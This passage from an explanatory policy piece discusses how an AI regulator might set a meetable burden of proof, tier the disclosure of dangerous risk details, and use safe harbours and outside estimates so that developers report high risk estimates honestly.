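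A developer can't prove that it has thought of every scenario, and a regulator who demanded such proof could block any release it disliked, so the burden of proof should be one that a developer can meet. The regulator could state in advance which tests, records and outside reviews it expects for a given kind of release. Once the developer has supplied them, the regulator would have to give specific reasons for refusing the release. A developer should have to supply more evidence for a release it can't reverse, such as letting anyone download the AI system, than for one where it can withdraw access the next day.

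### Who sees the dangerous details

Jan and Charbel acknowledge that a published risk model could help attackers, but they also point out that outsiders can only correct a risk model that they can read. The usual compromise is **tiered disclosure**, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. One version might look like this:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | The kinds of scenario, the structure of the risk model, the overall estimate with its range, and the regulator's findings |
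| Vetted researchers and other developers | Methods, near misses, and how often safeguards failed in tests |
| The regulator and its appointed reviewers | Everything, including attack steps and the value of each parameter |

The EU already has two of these tiers. The AI Office receives the risk report with almost no redactions, while the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Jackson and colleagues would also vary access within a tier, so that a reader cleared to see the cyberattack scenarios would not automatically see the biological ones.

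Developers might hide embarrassing material in the secret tier by calling it dangerous. California's law provides a partial safeguard. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator could check a random sample of these redactions. It should also avoid collecting more than it can protect. An office that held every developer's attack scenarios would attract spies, so reviewers might read the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises without taking copies.

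### Making a high estimate safe to report

If a high estimate delays a release and a low one doesn't, developers will learn to report low ones. Fines for dishonesty may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion, so that the maximum EU fine is €1.2 billion, and an honest estimate would cause a delay that costs €500 million. A company that cared only about money would understate the risk unless the chance of receiving the full fine was above 42%:

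500 / 1,200 = 0.42

The real chance is probably much lower, because risk estimates involve judgment and it is hard to prove that a judgment was dishonest. Employees may also write less down if they fear that a frank estimate will be used in court.

A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects people from some penalties if they report honestly. Jackson and colleagues recommend one for developers and others who disclose a risk scenario before a safeguard exists. Their workshop participants cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots and airlines don't have to confess directly to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA generally waives the penalty when a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation.

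Some protections for candid reporting already exist for AI. Developers that sign the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts developers' statements about catastrophic risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption protects a candid high estimate, but it could also protect a careless low one if courts interpret "reasonable" loosely.

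Under a safe harbour, a developer that reports a high risk would still have to add protections, but the regulator would not fine it for the estimate or treat the number as evidence of negligence. Fines would be for things that someone can establish, such as hiding a test result or claiming that a safeguard was running when it was off. A safe harbour can't remove every disincentive to report a high risk, because there would be little point in asking for the estimate if the regulator did nothing in response.

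The regulator can also reduce the developer's incentive to distort its risk estimate. If the required safeguards depend partly on capability tests and on estimates from an outside team, the developer gains less by understating the risk in its own estimate. If a well-supported estimate of medium risk leads to lighter conditions than an unsupported estimate of low risk, the developer gains more by running tests than by assuming the risk is low.

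Employees can also alert a regulator to violations. 高 reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to do this. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about the hack of Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### The case against heavy validation

Thorough validation takes a lot of staff time. Some of the staff who spent months on Anthropic's pilot risk report could have spent that time improving the safeguards. A large company can spare the staff, but a small one may not. The EU's rules let smaller companies give less detail. They also ease the duties for an AI system that scores no higher than an already assessed one on relevant tests and raises no materially new scenario. This saves work on minor releases but helps little at the frontier, where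 each new system is meant to be more capable than the last.

Delay is the more serious objection. An AI system awaiting approval can't help anyone, including defenders who would use it to find flaws in their own software. A careful developer could also fall behind a careless one in a country with no such rules. Regulators can reduce the delay by reviewing a developer's methods before the AI system is finished, which leaves only the new test results to check at the end. They can also allow a limited release during the review. The most capable systems would still face some delay. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often reviews find something that changes a decision, so the regulator should count those cases and publish the total.

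A third worry is false precision. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues doubted that more detailed risk models are justified when the data are so poor, because extra detail can make a result look accurate while making it depend on assumptions that nobody can support. If a regulator rewarded long reports and precise figures, developers would produce longer reports and more precise figures. Jan and Charbel mention that experts and superforecasters differ about a hundredfold on some of these risks, and more documentation will not remove that disagreement.

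This is a good argument against demanding a single number, but a weaker one against validation, because a reviewer can also find that a risk model is too elaborate for its evidence. The regulator could ask for the simplest model that supports the decision, with a range for the risk and the reasons for that range. A developer that reports a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 tells the regulator more than one that reports only 1 in 10,000. If the risk limit falls inside the range, the regulator can require a test or a stronger safeguard, but should not press the developer to invent a narrower range.
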